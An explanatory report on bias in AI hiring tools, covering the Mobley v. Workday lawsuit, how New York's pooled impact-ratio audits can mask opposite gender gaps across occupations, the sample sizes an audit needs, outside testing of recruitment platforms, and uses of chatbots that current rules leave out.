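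Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal that law. Applicants can still sue, but a federal agency is less likely to investigate for them, which makes a big difference when the evidence is inside an employer's software.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American case began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening tools and got none. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some rejections allegedly came within hours. Mobley and the other plaintiffs argue that the tools learn from employers' existing staff and so repeat old biases. Workday disputes this, saying that its tools assess qualifications and that employers control who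 gets rejected.

Sex discrimination became part of the case only after Mobley asked in November 2025 to add that claim and three more plaintiffs. The table shows the status of the claims after Judge Rita Lin ruled on them in 2026.

| Claim | Position after the 2026 rulings |
|---|---|
| Sex | Continues under federal and Californian law |
| Race | Mobley's claim continues, but the judge dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's separate federal claim |
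| Age | Continues, because the judge held that federal law protects job applicants from disparate impact as well as employees |

The judge dismissed the Asian American plaintiff's claim because the plaintiffs had added it without permission, not because the evidence was weak. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the California claims survived because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. On this reasoning, a software company can be directly responsible for its own part in hiring, even if the applicant lives in another state. The judge issued the age ruling in March (HR Dive, 2026) and in July refused to let Workday appeal it immediately.

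These rulings decided which claims could continue, not whether Workday's tools discriminate. Gao and colleagues describe a June 2026 ruling as requiring Workday to face class-action claims, but the judge has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of all similar applicants. She will hear arguments on 9 March 2027. More than 15,000 people have joined a separate group for the federal age claim. That group has only preliminary approval, and Workday wants the judge to break it up.

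Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's latest arguments, which show how hard such a case is to prove. The plaintiffs are challenging three features, which Workday says two companies built using different data. Each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up. Workday also says the records the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert couldn't analyse age.

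One of its other arguments is less convincing. The plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. But most applications fail anyway. According to BIN 1230, Workday's software handled about 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or roughly 13 applications per offer. A biased tool could make rejection more likely for one group without creating a new kind of outcome. Detecting that would require comparing rejection rates by group, with and without the tool.

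### How a pooled audit can miss the bias

New York's audits use the impact ratio, the same measure as the Danish study. In the city's worked example, which uses hypothetical data, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women (their rate divided by men's) is 0.979. The rates are nearly equal, but the example combines data from several employers and doesn't separate different kinds of job, so women could still be selected less often for some of them.

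The next table shows what such a total could hide.

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation A | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 for women |
| Occupation B | 35 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.70 for men |
| Both together | 85 of 200 | 85 of 200 | 1.0 |

Both occupations fall below 0.80, the level American agencies have long used as a rule of thumb for disparate impact, but their combined score is a perfect 1.0. The city's rules don't require separate results for each occupation, so an employer could publish only the combined score. This matters because the Bocconi experiment and several others found opposite gaps of this kind, though smaller ones.

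A balanced total wouldn't necessarily protect the employer in court. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court considered a written test that Black employees passed at about 68% of the rate of white employees. The employer then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates, but the court held that this didn't excuse the test. A woman rejected for occupation A could similarly argue that passing other women for occupation B doesn't excuse her rejection.

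Splitting the results by occupation still wouldn't be enough to find the bias if the auditor looked only for ratios below 0.80. With the 4.8-point gap from the Bocconi simulation, women's ratio would be 0.90 if 50% of men passed, and it would drop below 0.80 only if fewer than 24% did. Of the 13 models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender bias, only Claude 3 Haiku would have had a ratio below 0.80 (about 0.79, for men), and the other 12 would have had ratios of at least 0.95.

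For tools that give scores, the calculation can also miss a gap among the top scorers. Under New York's rules, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median, the middle score of everyone assessed. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above it, but the employer interviews only the top 20 people, 13 men and 7 women. The official ratio would be 1.0, while the ratio for interviews would be 0.54.

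The impact ratio also can't separate bias from real differences between applicants. If the women who apply for a job are better qualified on average, a tool could mark them all down and still select equal shares of women and men.

### What an audit by occupation would need

An auditor would need each applicant's gender, a consistent label for the occupation, the tool's score and the cut-off the employer used. Applicants' qualifications would help explain any gender gap. The auditor would also have to record the model version and the employer's settings, because changing either could change the result.

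The harder problem is finding enough applicants. Occupation A has 100 female and 100 male applicants, so the true impact ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.97. The next table shows roughly how many applicants an auditor would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

| Pass rates | Equal numbers of women and men | Women are 10% of applicants |
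|---|---|---|
| 50% of men, 35% of women | 170 women, 170 men | 95 women, 850 men |
| 50% of men, 45.2% of women | 1,700 women, 1,700 men | 940 women, 8,500 men |

A vendor that supplies hundreds of employers might get this many applications for one kind of job, and New York's rules already let employers share an audit if they contribute their data. Vendors could therefore pool data across employers and audit each occupation separately. Pooling could still hide a problem at one employer if employers use different settings.

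Testing many occupations also produces false alarms. If an auditor checked 98 occupations, as many as in the Bocconi experiment, about five would show a significant gap by chance even if the tool were fair. A simpler first step would be to group occupations by their share of women, for example under 10% and over 80%. This needs far fewer applicants and would reveal gaps in opposite directions that cancel out in a single total.

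Auditing a single trade would require adjusting one rule, which currently lets an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The rule is sensible when a group is too small to analyse, but here it could exclude the few women who applied.

Using paired CVs also reduces the sample size needed. If one pair in ten gets different answers, as with Claude 3 Haiku, about 340 pairs would be enough to detect a 4.8-point gap. But a paired test would miss bias in the writing of the CVs, as explained earlier, and it requires access to the tool with the settings the employer uses.

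### Testing a hiring tool from outside

A campaign group has shown that outsiders can test commercial tools, but that doing so is difficult. For Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, investigators tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. They created ten identical job listings for a technologist and ten candidates with identical CVs, then sent one candidate to each listing. They also had all ten candidates apply to the same listing, and repeated the tests with a legal job.

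Both platforms gave different scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected. The platforms also scored generic CVs written by ChatGPT higher than the human-written ones, even though the generic versions didn't name the candidate's employers or universities.

The published findings don't compare women with men, so they are not evidence of gender bias. But they show that submitting one woman's CV and one man's would prove as little here as it does with a chatbot.

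Repeating the test solves this, but it can take hundreds of runs. Suppose the scores for one CV typically vary by about 5 points (one standard deviation) and the tool marks women down by 1 point. An auditor would need about 390 scores for each version of the CV to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. With ten scores per version, the auditor could reliably detect only a gap of 6 or 7 points. A platform might also notice hundreds of identical applications and block them.

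Privacy International could see the scores because it had set up the job listings itself, but applicants usually can't see theirs. An outside test also uses the tester's own settings, while a real employer might add questions that automatically reject some applicants, or later update the tool. Regulators could address these problems by requiring vendors to give independent researchers a test account with realistic settings and to keep records of changes to the model.

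### Uses that these rules leave out

Most of these rules apply when an organisation makes a decision about someone. New York's law covers only hiring and promotion. The EU's high-risk rules for education concern matters such as admission, assessment and cheating in exams, so they would cover a university's admissions software and could cover a school's marking tool. If a girl asks a general chatbot at home which careers would suit her, the rules probably would not apply, because no organisation is making a decision about her.

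The same is true of a woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request. A low suggestion could cost her money without the employer treating her differently from anyone else. Laws against sex discrimination in services might apply to the chatbot's developer, but this seems largely untested.

An applicant's own writing assistant also falls outside the hiring rules. If it leaves out a woman's achievements, an audit of the employer's tool may record her lower score but not its cause.

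The law is less clear on managers' use of chatbots. The EU's rules cover systems intended for evaluating workers, and an employer that repurposes a general chatbot for this could take on some of a developer's legal duties. New York's law covers simplified outputs such as scores, rankings and recommendations, so it might not cover an appraisal that a chatbot drafts in ordinary prose, even if the manager later uses it to decide who gets promoted.
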